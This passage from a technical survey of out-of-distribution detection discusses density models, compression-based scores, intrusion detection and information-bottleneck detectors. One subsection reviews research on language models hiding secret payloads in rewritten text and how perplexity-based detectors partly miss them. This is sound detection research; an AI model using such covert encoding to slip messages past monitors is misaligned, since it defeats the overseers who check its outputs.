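| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Much of this success comes from testing images in batches. Real photographs range from plain to cluttered, so the surprisal of a single ordinary image can be far from the average. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) scored images one at a time by how far their surprisal lay from the average. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the AUROC was 0.887 for house numbers but 0.363 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. For the faces, this was worse than flagging only low likelihood, which had given 0.635.

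Larger batches do not always help. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and OOD images from CIFAR-100, the test of Nalisnick and colleagues flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters in assorted typefaces almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every batch size. A Glow model trained on faces did even worse, because CIFAR photographs had an average surprisal closer to that of the training faces than new faces did.

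Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain how this can happen. The test accounts for the entropy of the ordinary data but not that of the incoming data, so a lower entropy and a larger divergence can cancel out. If the OOD inputs in the example keep their standard deviation of one half but the mean of every number moves from 0 to 0.866, the divergence rises from 0.318 to 0.693 nats per dimension. That equals the amount by which their entropy is lower than that of the ordinary data, so the average surprisal is the same for both sources. Because the surprisal of the OOD inputs also varies less around this average, they look more typical than ordinary inputs do, and the AUROC of the typicality score is 0.37. Averaging the 3,072 numbers in a single input would clearly distinguish the two sources.

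### Comparing two density models

The optimal test divides the densities of an input under its two possible sources. Without the OOD density, a developer can substitute a background model r, which describes features common to many kinds of input. The score is

log p(x) − log r(x)

and a low value is suspicious.

Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this method while working with bacterial DNA (*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019). They trained an autoregressive model on sequences from known bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. Likelihood separated the new classes from the known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies between bacteria from 16.5% to 75% and often does not distinguish new classes from known ones.

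Ren and colleagues' background model has the same design as the main one, but they trained it on ordinary sequences with random errors added. In most experiments, they replaced 10% to 20% of the letters. The errors destroy the patterns specific to known bacteria but leave overall statistics largely intact. If both models describe those statistics equally well, they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The same method raised the AUROC of a PixelCNN from about 0.09 to over 0.99 when the training images showed clothing and the OOD images showed digits. Ren and colleagues chose the error rate using a third collection of images as stand-in OOD data, though they also describe a way to simulate such data.

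Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the ratio also removes the entropy of the incoming data. Averaged over inputs from q, it is

[−H(q) − KL(q||p)] − [−H(q) − KL(q||r)] = KL(q||r) − KL(q||p)

For ordinary inputs under a perfect model, the average score is KL(p||r). Detection now depends on the choice of background. In the original Gaussian example, with r = N(0, 0.5 I), ordinary inputs score 0.15 nats per dimension and OOD inputs score −0.22, which is the right order. With the wider background N(0, 2I), ordinary inputs score 0.10 and OOD inputs 0.28, so the detector fails again. The entropy still cancels, but this background is much further from the OOD inputs than from the ordinary ones.

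Adding random errors to training data can widen the background in this way, but results on images have been uneven. For flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.851 with Kim and Yoon's flow and 0.299 with Kamkari and colleagues' flow. The ratio also did badly where plain likelihood works, lowering the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.302 when Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10. A developer who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect cannot tell beforehand whether the ratio will help. Other versions replace the background model with one trained on millions of unrelated images, or with the compressed size of the image.

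### High density in a small volume

Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox by noting that the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. A model can therefore give house numbers a very high density and still never generate them if the region they occupy has almost no volume.

A region can have a high probability density and still hold little of the total probability. Suppose a model in three dimensions has two separate clusters, a thin sheet with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, and a thin rod with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If the rod holds one thousandth of the probability, the density at its centre is still ten times that at the centre of the sheet. The number of directions in which a point can move freely is called the local intrinsic dimension, and it is one for the rod and two for the sheet. Simple images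 such as digits have fewer ways to vary than complicated ones, which would explain why models assign higher likelihoods to OOD data than to their training data only when the OOD data are simpler.

To estimate the dimension from a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute how the image would change if each number in z changed slightly. They then count the independent directions in which the image changes by more than a small threshold, which they set using only training images. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to many copies of the image and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the sheet or rod, so they subtract the number of independent directions from the total number of dimensions to get the estimate.

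Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. The table gives AUROCs for flows.

| Training data | OOD images | Likelihood | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |

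With a diffusion model, the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.064 to 0.944. Unlike the ratio, the method did not worsen detection in the easy cases. However, the comparison somewhat favours the method, because a detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate in many ways, and the reported AUROC uses whichever pair caught the most OOD test images. A developer without OOD data would have to choose a pair without knowing which works best.

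The flows also assigned lower likelihood to their own samples than to OOD images. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence that poor fit is not the main cause, since a model's own samples fit it by definition. The Gaussian example behaves the same way.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

If low entropy makes OOD inputs look likely, adding noise to them should make them easier to detect. Kim and Yoon tested this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces, adding random noise only to the OOD images of house numbers. The AUROC of plain likelihood rose to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In the Gaussian example, noise with a variance above 0.75 has the same effect.

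Adding noise only to OOD inputs would require identifying them first, so Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds more noise to inputs that look less like the training data. It uses ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to compute a feature vector for the new input and for every training image. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ), where λ is the highest cosine similarity between the new input's vector and any training image's vector. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

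Kim and Yoon compared this with the similarity λ used as a score by itself. They also tried a version that throws away the image and gives the flow nothing but noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × (1 − λ). These are AUROCs for a residual flow, a different design from Glow:

| Training data | OOD images | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise without the image | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
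| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Similarity alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs in the full comparison. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from the ImageNet classifier, and the flow converts the amount of noise back into a score. This is clearest in the noise-only version, where the image affects the score only through λ.

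Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats similarity. To test whether the flow can add anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated ordinary from OOD inputs only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82. But the ordinary data in that test were house numbers, and plain likelihood already scores above 0.99 on those, so the noise removed most of the useful evidence. The experiments support the entropy account of the paradox better than they support SPEM as a detector.

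### Better models that detect worse

It would be natural to hope that more accurate density models will solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested this in three settings.

The first was a mixture model of the features that a ResNet-50 computes from ImageNet photographs, with one bell-shaped cluster for each class. The clusters started with their measured shape and gradually became spheres. As they changed, the model fitted ordinary images less well but got steadily better at detecting new classes from ImageNet-OOD.

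The second used RealNVP flows of several sizes trained on faces, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD inputs. The flows that fitted faces worst also detected OOD inputs poorly. As the fit improved, detection improved at first, then declined.

Li and colleagues scored images by the denoising error of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This error approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score detected out-of-distribution nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on those images. A model that has learned how neighbouring pixels relate in photographs can apply the same knowledge to stripes or cobblestones.

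The results show that likelihood on ordinary data is an unreliable guide when choosing a detector. This doesn't mean a worse model is generally a better detector. A very poor fit also hurts, as the RealNVP results show, and the sphere in the first experiment is only one way to make a model worse.

Another example from Li and colleagues suggests why. In it, the training data are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will give a typical dog a hundredth of the likelihood of a typical cat. These likelihoods are accurate but useless for detecting airplanes. A model of only the categories "dog" and "cat" would work better, though choosing the right level of detail requires some idea of what counts as unusual.

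### The choice of coordinates

A density also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data, as the second section describes. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, argue that this dependence alone prevents even an exact density from guaranteeing detection.

In the Gaussian example, one can replace each number with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Ordinary inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every dimension. Their density is 1 everywhere in that range, so every input has the same likelihood. The typicality test also fails, because every surprisal equals the entropy.

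Something similar happens in Glow, a real flow. Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of its log-likelihood separately. Under the density of z alone, house numbers were slightly less likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, as they should be. Adding the volume term, which converts that density to pixel coordinates, reversed the order.

Li and colleagues make a related objection, that typicality depends on the statistic used to judge it. A vector of zeros is highly atypical of N(0, I) when judged by its Euclidean norm, but typical when judged by the mean of its entries, which is close to zero for ordinary inputs too. The formal definition specifies surprisal as the statistic, but surprisal is computed from a density and so depends on the coordinates.

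The choice of coordinates cannot fully explain the paradox, however. Digital images have a finite number of possible values, so a model can assign each image a probability, rather than a density, that does not depend on how the file is encoded. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 predicts such probabilities for each pixel value, but it still assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The entropy account also covers this case, because the decomposition into entropy and divergence holds for both probabilities and densities.

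## Compressed size of the input

A file compressor can replace a density model because the length of its output is also a surprisal. The compressor needs no training data.

### The shortest program

The ideal compressed length of x is its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for the first language written in the second.

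No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one with K above two million bits. Such a string exists because there are too few short programs to print every string. But the program that printed it would be little more than a million bits long, so the string's K could not be above two million bits.

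A compressor still gives an upper bound. The compressed file C(x) and its decompressor together form a program that prints x, so

K(x) ≤ |C(x)| + c

where c is the length of the decompressor. The bound can be very loose. A short program prints the first million digits of pi, but an ordinary compressor finds no pattern in them and needs more than three bits per digit.

DEFLATE, the method inside zip files and PNG images, replaces a repeated stretch with an instruction to copy earlier text. With its standard code table it can reach these sizes:

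| String | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| "ab" sixteen times | 32 bytes | 5 bytes |
| q7m2xk94tzb0wj5vc81hrn6ypd3sgfa2 | 32 bytes | 34 bytes |
| keep all my files | 17 bytes | 19 bytes |
| wipe all my files | 17 bytes | 19 bytes |

Compressed length easily separates the first string, which is regular, from the second, which is not. It also gives evidence about a string's source. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length can shrink by 21 bits or more. The first string shrinks by 216 bits, so it almost certainly did not come from a source of random bytes.

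The last two strings have the same compressed length because neither contains a repeated stretch that would save space if copied. Compressed length doesn't reflect their opposite effects on a user's files. Similarly, encrypted holiday photographs and encrypted stolen records are equally incompressible because both look random.

### Worms and network traffic

Wehner (2005), in *Analyzing Worms and Network Traffic using Compression*, applied compressors to internet worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and to the traffic of a small site with about ten users. The first score was a network session's compressed length divided by its original length. Chat and terminal sessions compressed well, while encrypted logins over the SSH protocol hardly compressed.

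SSH traffic is normally encrypted and hard to compress, so an intruder who breaks into an SSH server and opens a plain command shell on the same port would produce an unusually compressible session. Wehner wrote an extension for the Snort intrusion detection system that can raise an alarm when the ratio of compressed to original size on that port falls below 0.9. On a port that normally carries plain web pages, an encrypted session would be suspicious because its ratio would be unusually high, so the extension accepts both a lower and an upper limit. Wehner disagreed with earlier work that had expected attacks to be simpler than normal traffic.

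The ratio cannot distinguish one encrypted protocol from another, and Wehner gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it. The baseline can also include malicious traffic. Most of the email sessions captured at the site carried compressed viruses, so email compressed badly, and a limit based on the average ratio for email would have treated viruses as normal.

Wehner's second score, the normalized compression distance, compares an input with a known example:

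NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is compressed length and xy is the two files joined together. If x and y share long passages, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one, so the distance is small. A recorded attack on a web server had a distance of 0.608 from a repeat of the same attack and 0.638 from a variant. An alarm set at 0.8 caught both, and copying the whole website raised no false alarms. Of 719 worms in a collection, 284 had a relative from the same family. The nearest neighbour identified the family correctly for 179 of these, and another 39 matches were wrong.

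The distance relies on labelled examples to identify malicious inputs, so it detects only attacks that resemble known ones. Wehner acknowledges that an attacker can defeat these methods by mixing random data into the traffic.

### Adversarial images and texts

Adversarial changes to an image often look like faint noise, and noise compresses badly. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) argue in *One Bit Matters* that such changes exploit redundant features, which carry information beyond what is needed to determine the label. They expected altered inputs to be more complex than natural ones, and measured the entropy of images and their size in bytes after low-quality JPEG compression.

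| Images | MNIST entropy | MNIST size | CIFAR-10 entropy | CIFAR-10 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.741 | 431.40 | 9.595 | 741.36 |
| FGSM | 2.488 | 503.54 | 9.937 | 872.40 |
| DeepFool | 4.844 | 510.41 | 9.675 | 743.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.094 | 437.27 | 9.621 | 741.56 |

Every attack raised both averages, but by very different amounts. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the kind that projected gradient descent repeats, made CIFAR-10 files 18% larger. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that alters the label, made them 0.2% and 0.03% larger. The 0.03% increase is a fifth of a byte per image. Low-quality JPEG discards fine detail, which probably removed some of the signal. Before the JPEG step, FGSM files were 47% larger than unaltered ones and DeepFool files were 1.9% larger.

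Wang and colleagues report only averages, so the overlap between the sizes of natural and altered images is unknown. If, for illustration, the CIFAR-10 sizes followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 50 bytes, the AUROC would be 0.97 for FGSM, 0.51 for DeepFool and 0.50 for Carlini–Wagner. Even with a standard deviation of 5 bytes, DeepFool would reach only 0.59. A detector has no unaltered original to compare with the image, so natural differences in size, such as those between images of a clear sky and a leafy tree, can easily hide a change of one or two bytes.

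The differences look larger in text. In film reviews, altered words averaged 3.0 to 3.5 bytes after compression, compared with 2.2 for the words they replaced. In news articles, altered words averaged 3.2 to 3.3 bytes and the originals 1.9. But these measurements cover only the altered words, which a defender would first have to find. Changing five words in a long review would add about five bytes to the total. Wang and colleagues suggest using compressed size as a first filter for attacks in future work, but they test no detector.

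### Blank images and noise

Unusual images can be either simpler or more complex than ordinary ones. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored images by compressed size alone, treating CIFAR-10 photographs as ordinary and large sizes as suspicious. The AUROC was 1.000 for random noise, but 0.000 for images of a single colour and 0.077 for house numbers. Flagging small sizes instead would catch the single-colour images but miss all the noise.

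An upper and a lower limit, like those in the Snort extension, would catch inputs at both extremes but still pass unfamiliar images of moderate complexity. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.483, so their compressed sizes were distributed much like those of CIFAR-10.

### Subtracting compressed size from surprisal

Density models also tend to give simple images high likelihood, which is how house numbers come to look more ordinary than photographs. Serrà and colleagues found correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 when they compared compressed size with log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. Their correction subtracts one length from the other, both in bits per dimension:

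S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the compressed length, and a high S is suspicious. If the compressor assigns x the probability 2^(−L(x)), then S is a log-likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model. Unlike the background model of Ren and colleagues, the compressor requires no training.

Subtracting the compressed size brings S near zero for both noise and single-colour images. An autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 had an average surprisal of 8.22 bits per dimension on noise, and no compressor can average below 8 on uniform noise. The model's surprisal on single-colour images was only 0.25, and these compress to almost zero bits per dimension. For ordinary photographs, S is well below zero because the trained model predicts them much better than a general compressor does.

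The table gives AUROCs for a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score is the distance of an image's log-likelihood from the average.

| OOD images | Surprisal | Two-sided | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
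| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These results are somewhat inflated, because the scores for ordinary inputs came from photographs in the training set. S should not distinguish new CIFAR-10 photographs from those, which would give an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUROC was 0.618. The same difference between seen and unseen images probably also raised the AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100.

The choice of compressor also affects detection. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on clothing and tested it on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Yet compressors mostly agree on which collections of images are more complex, with rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025).

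Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, also found cases where the subtraction fails, and propose keeping the two numbers separate. They fit a mixture of bell curves to pairs of numbers from the ordinary images, the compressed size and the log-density of the flow's internal list z, and flag inputs whose pair is improbable. This detected every OOD collection in their own tests. Kim and Yoon tested both methods again with PNG and a residual flow:

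| Training data | OOD images | Surprisal | S | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.892 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.405 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.992 |

The subtraction fixed the worst failures but made detection fail in the last row, where surprisal alone had worked. As with the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, the result depends on how well the background model fits each source. If PNG uses far more unnecessary bits on clothing than on digits, clothing gets a low S and looks ordinary. The mixture did better there but failed on faces when CIFAR-10 was the training data. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a complexity correction to diffusion models, whose likelihoods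 depend similarly on complexity.

With an ideal compressor the subtraction has a strong justification. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, study the randomness deficiency

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P*)

where K(x|P*) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the shortest description of the ordinary distribution P. If x really came from P, a deficiency of 20 bits or more has a probability below one in a million. Up to a constant, this score detects every anomaly that any test in a very broad class can detect, including tests nobody has thought of yet. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a set of sensors that all get stuck at the same idle value. Each reading may be plausible by itself, but together they have a much shorter description than their probability would suggest. PNG, by contrast, has no description of P and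 recognises only a few kinds of pattern, so the guarantee does not carry over to S.

### Hidden payloads in text

Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, considers a language model that rewrites a text M₁ as M₂ to carry a secret payload P, and states that

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

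where n is the combined length of the two texts and O(log n) is an error term that grows no faster than a constant times log n. The theorem assumes that a fixed program can extract P from M₂ and that P is independent of M₁. It also assumes that the two texts have the same meaning, in the sense that some description S is enough to reconstruct either text with only a constant number of extra bits.

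The proof recovers the payload P from M₂, then recovers M₁ from M₂ through S, and concludes that M₂ contains the information in both. Recovering M₁ this way requires M₂ to determine S, but the definition guarantees only that S determines the texts. If M₁ also determined S, it would determine M₂ and therefore P, so P could not be independent of M₁.

The bound does hold if a fixed program can recover the exact original from the rewritten text. Ordinary rewriting loses the original wording, and the payload can take its place. Suppose a text uses "big" or "large" at random in twenty places, and a writer changes those choices to encode a 20-bit message. The new choices replace the old ones, so the complexity stays about the same. Shportko also cites steganographic schemes in which texts with and without a payload have identical distributions, so no detector can tell them apart.

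Since K is uncomputable, Shportko substitutes perplexity, which some filters also compute for prompts. The Binoculars score divides a text's log-perplexity under one language model by its cross-perplexity, a measure of how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. The difference in this score between two texts tracks their difference in K only if the texts are equally long, the denominator is nearly constant, and the first model's average surprisal is close to K per token for every text. No real model meets the last condition for texts like the digits of pi.

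In the experiment, a model rewrote passages of one to six sentences so that each sentence suggested one of eight colours, which hides three bits per sentence. To suggest red, it inserted "bloodshed" into a sentence about finishing a project. A second model read the colours correctly 95.7% of the time. Across 300 passages, the average Binoculars score was 1.649 with the hidden bits and 1.338 after another model had paraphrased the text. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the standard deviations were 1.230 and 0.728, and paraphrasing lowered the score in only 63.3% of pairs. If the scores were normally distributed with these means and standard deviations, the AUROC would be about 0.59.

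The comparison also leaves out the original passages, so it does not test whether hiding a payload raises complexity. The second model decoded 54.8% of the paraphrases' colours correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the paraphrases still carried part of the payload. Six sentences hide at most 18 bits, while log₂ n, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant, is about 13 for two texts of 600 characters. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at that length. The higher scores may come from odd wording, such as the misplaced "bloodshed".

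## Information in a network's internal representations

A classifier can discard most of the information in an image because it only has to name what the image shows, whereas a file compressor must keep enough to rebuild its input. Some detectors score an input by how much information the network's internal representations carry or by how many bits it takes to encode them.

### The information bottleneck

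Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. The goal is a representation Z that keeps what the input X reveals about the label Y and discards the rest, which means maximising

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

Here β is the penalty for each bit that Z retains about the input. When β is zero, there is no reason to discard anything, and when β is very large, the best representation ignores the input.

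Nobody can compute either term for photographs, since both depend on the unknown distribution of photographs. The variational information bottleneck replaces them with bounds that suit ordinary training. An encoder p(z|x) assigns each image a bell curve of possible codes z instead of a single code, and a classifier q(y|z) predicts the label from a code drawn from that curve. A third distribution, m(z), approximates how the codes of all training images are spread. Training maximises the average of

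log q(y|z) − β log [p(z|x) / m(z)]

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, averaged over the possible codes of one image and without the β, is the rate of that image:

R(x) = KL(p(z|x)||m(z))

The rate is the number of extra bits needed to encode the image for someone who knows only the overall distribution of codes. Averaged over ordinary images, it equals I(Z; X) plus the divergence of m(z) from the true distribution of codes. The average rate is therefore never below the mutual information, so lowering it limits how much information Z can retain about the image.

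Suppose each code is a single number and m(z) is N(0,1). If the encoder gives one image a bell curve centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its rate is 0.64 bits. The same curve centred at 3, where ordinary codes are rare, has a rate of 6.95 bits. The rate works much like surprisal under a density model, but in a space with very few dimensions. If the encoder gives an OOD image the same curve as the first image, its rate is also 0.64 bits, however strange its pixels are.

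### Clothing, digits and mirrored clothing

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested the rate as a detector score. They trained a bottleneck network and an ordinary classifier with the same core design on FashionMNIST clothing images. The bottleneck network used codes of three numbers and a mixture of 200 Gaussians for m(z). The networks' accuracies were 92.8% and 92.9%, respectively. The OOD images were random noise, MNIST digits, and clothing from the test set mirrored left to right or turned upside down. Mirroring leaves properties such as overall brightness unchanged, so a detector has to respond to the orientation of the clothes.

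The table gives AUROCs. The temperature is the number that divides the logits, as in ODIN.

| OOD images | Ordinary classifier, largest probability | Ordinary classifier, entropy | Ordinary classifier at temperature 100, entropy | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| Digits | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Mirrored left to right | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
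| Upside down | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |

The rate beat both scores of the unmodified classifier on all four collections. But dividing that classifier's logits by 100 (a temperature of 100), which needs no retraining, did better still on noise and upside-down clothing. On clothing mirrored left to right, the largest probability at this temperature reached an AUROC of 0.689, level with the rate. The rate had a clear lead in AUROC only on digits. It compared more favourably on FPR@95, accepting 34.4% of the upside-down clothing, against 38.5% for the temperature-scaled entropy. It also had the lower FPR@95 on digits and mirrored clothing.

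The rate does not reliably measure how uncertain the network's classification is. Its AUROC for detecting misclassified clothing was 0.847, compared with 0.912 for the bottleneck network's entropy. Some test images had a low rate and high entropy because they looked like ordinary clothing but could have belonged to either of two classes. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, although the network classified it as a handbag with certainty. In a smaller version with two-number codes, Alemi and colleagues examined the ten images with the highest rates among 10,000 normal and 10,000 upside-down images. Only five of the ten were upside down. Two of the others showed two pairs of trousers in one picture, which is rare in FashionMNIST, and the network labelled both correctly.

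### How much to compress

Ten equally common labels have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the smallest representation Z that loses no accuracy holds 3.32 bits about the image X, all of them about the label Y. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) sets this as the target. Its training objective minimises I(X; Z|Y), the information Z holds about the image beyond the label, and separately rewards I(Z; Y), the information Z holds about the label.

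On FashionMNIST, how well the rate worked as a score depended heavily on the compression. With light compression, the variational bottleneck separated clothing from noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When it was compressed to about 3.3 bits, the AUROC fell to 0.571 and the network was also less accurate. Fischer's objective still gave an AUROC of 1.000 at that level of compression. Keeping too little information seems to have hurt detection more than keeping too much, but results from four kinds of network on one small dataset aren't enough to be sure.

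Some of the other figures are inconsistent. For upside-down clothing under the new objective, Fischer reports an FPR@95 of 0.0% and an AUROC of 0.907. A detector that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and no OOD inputs must have an AUROC of at least 0.95, so one of the two numbers is wrong.

Fischer also tested adversarial images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which fooled the ordinary classifier every time and the bottleneck networks 36% to 55% of the time. The rate distinguished adversarial images from unaltered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.987, compared with 0.907 for the ordinary classifier's entropy. The attack used its default settings, which are designed to change the predicted label and do not account for the rate.

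### Entropy between the blocks of a trained network

A developer with a finished classifier may not want to train a bottleneck. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, take a trained network as it is and estimate how much information about an image one part of it discards. Image classifiers consist of blocks, each a few layers deep, and each block outputs a stack of grids called channels. If B(l) is the output of block l, the score is

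H(B(l−1)|B(l)) = H(B(l−1), B(l)) − H(B(l))

The conditional entropy of a network block's input given its output is the uncertainty that remains about the input once the output is known. EOOD classifies an input to the network as out-of-distribution when this value is low.

EOOD estimates the entropies for a single image by treating its channels as samples from a distribution and measuring each channel's distance to its nearest neighbours. Close neighbours imply high density and therefore low surprisal, and the entropy is the average surprisal. At test time, the method requires only the network and the image.

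The choice of block matters, but a developer may have no OOD images to guide it. EOOD makes substitutes by cutting each training image into nine squares and rearranging the squares. It then picks the block where the scores of whole and shuffled images differ most, relative to the largest difference for any image. This was the tenth block in a 12-block network trained on CIFAR-10 and the twelfth in a 16-block network trained on ImageNet. These blocks also performed best on real OOD images.

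The table gives the average FPR@95 over six OOD collections for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks. The "best rival" is the best of six other scores in that row.

| Training data and network | Largest probability | Energy | Best rival | EOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 65.8% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 39.8% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 81.8% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 43.4% |
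| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 78.1% | 74.3% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 78.8% | 71.9% | 55.4% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 79.7% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 59.8% |

The gains are large on small images but modest or absent on ImageNet. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, EOOD's AUROC was 0.773, below the 0.807 of plain energy. The averages also obscure opposite weaknesses in the VGG-16 and WideResNet networks trained on CIFAR-100, which a developer could not have predicted from the shuffled images. VGG-16 accepted 15.9% of house numbers and 78.9% of LSUN scenes, whereas WideResNet accepted 48.8% and 8.0%, respectively.

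The entropy values are unreliable because nearest-neighbour estimates need many samples when each sample has many dimensions, and one image provides only one sample per channel in the block. A biased estimate can still rank images well if the bias is similar for all of them. The benchmarks therefore support using EOOD as a score, but they provide little evidence about whether it measures the flow of information.

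### Features designed by a bottleneck

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper from 2025 that applies the bottleneck to the detector's own task. In their version, Y is no longer the class label. It records whether an input is ID or OOD. They start from Z, the features just before the classifier's final layer, and look for a modified feature T that minimises

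−[KL(OOD||ID) + KL(ID||OOD)] + α[I(Z; T) − β I(T; Y)]

where the two divergences compare the distributions of T for the two sources. The first bracket pushes the sources apart. The second charges for every bit that T retains about Z and gives a refund for bits about the source.

A simple case shows why the penalty on information is necessary. Suppose T is w times Z plus normal noise, and Z is normally distributed in each of two sources, with means one unit apart. The noise and both distributions of Z have a standard deviation of 1. When w rises from 3 to 10, each divergence between the sources grows only from 0.45 to 0.495 nats, because the data processing inequality caps it at 0.5, the divergence of the original features. The information T carries about Z within either source doubles, from 1.15 to 2.31 nats. Without the penalty, training would keep increasing w for almost no gain in divergence.

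For real networks, Mondal and colleagues treat each feature separately and assume that ID features follow a bell curve. The best modification then depends on the assumed OOD distribution. If OOD features also follow a bell curve, strong compression gives a function that levels off at large values, much like the earlier detector ReAct, which clips them. If OOD features have heavier tails, the best function also sets small values to zero. A function made of three straight segments, with seven adjustable numbers, can approximate all these shapes.

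To score an image, their detector passes each feature through this function, feeds the results to the network's final layer and computes the energy. They choose the seven numbers by searching for the highest AUROC on sample images of both kinds. The theory therefore supplies only the family of shapes, and the detector in the benchmarks never minimises the bottleneck objective or computes any mutual information.

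| Training data | Largest probability | Energy | Shaped features | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
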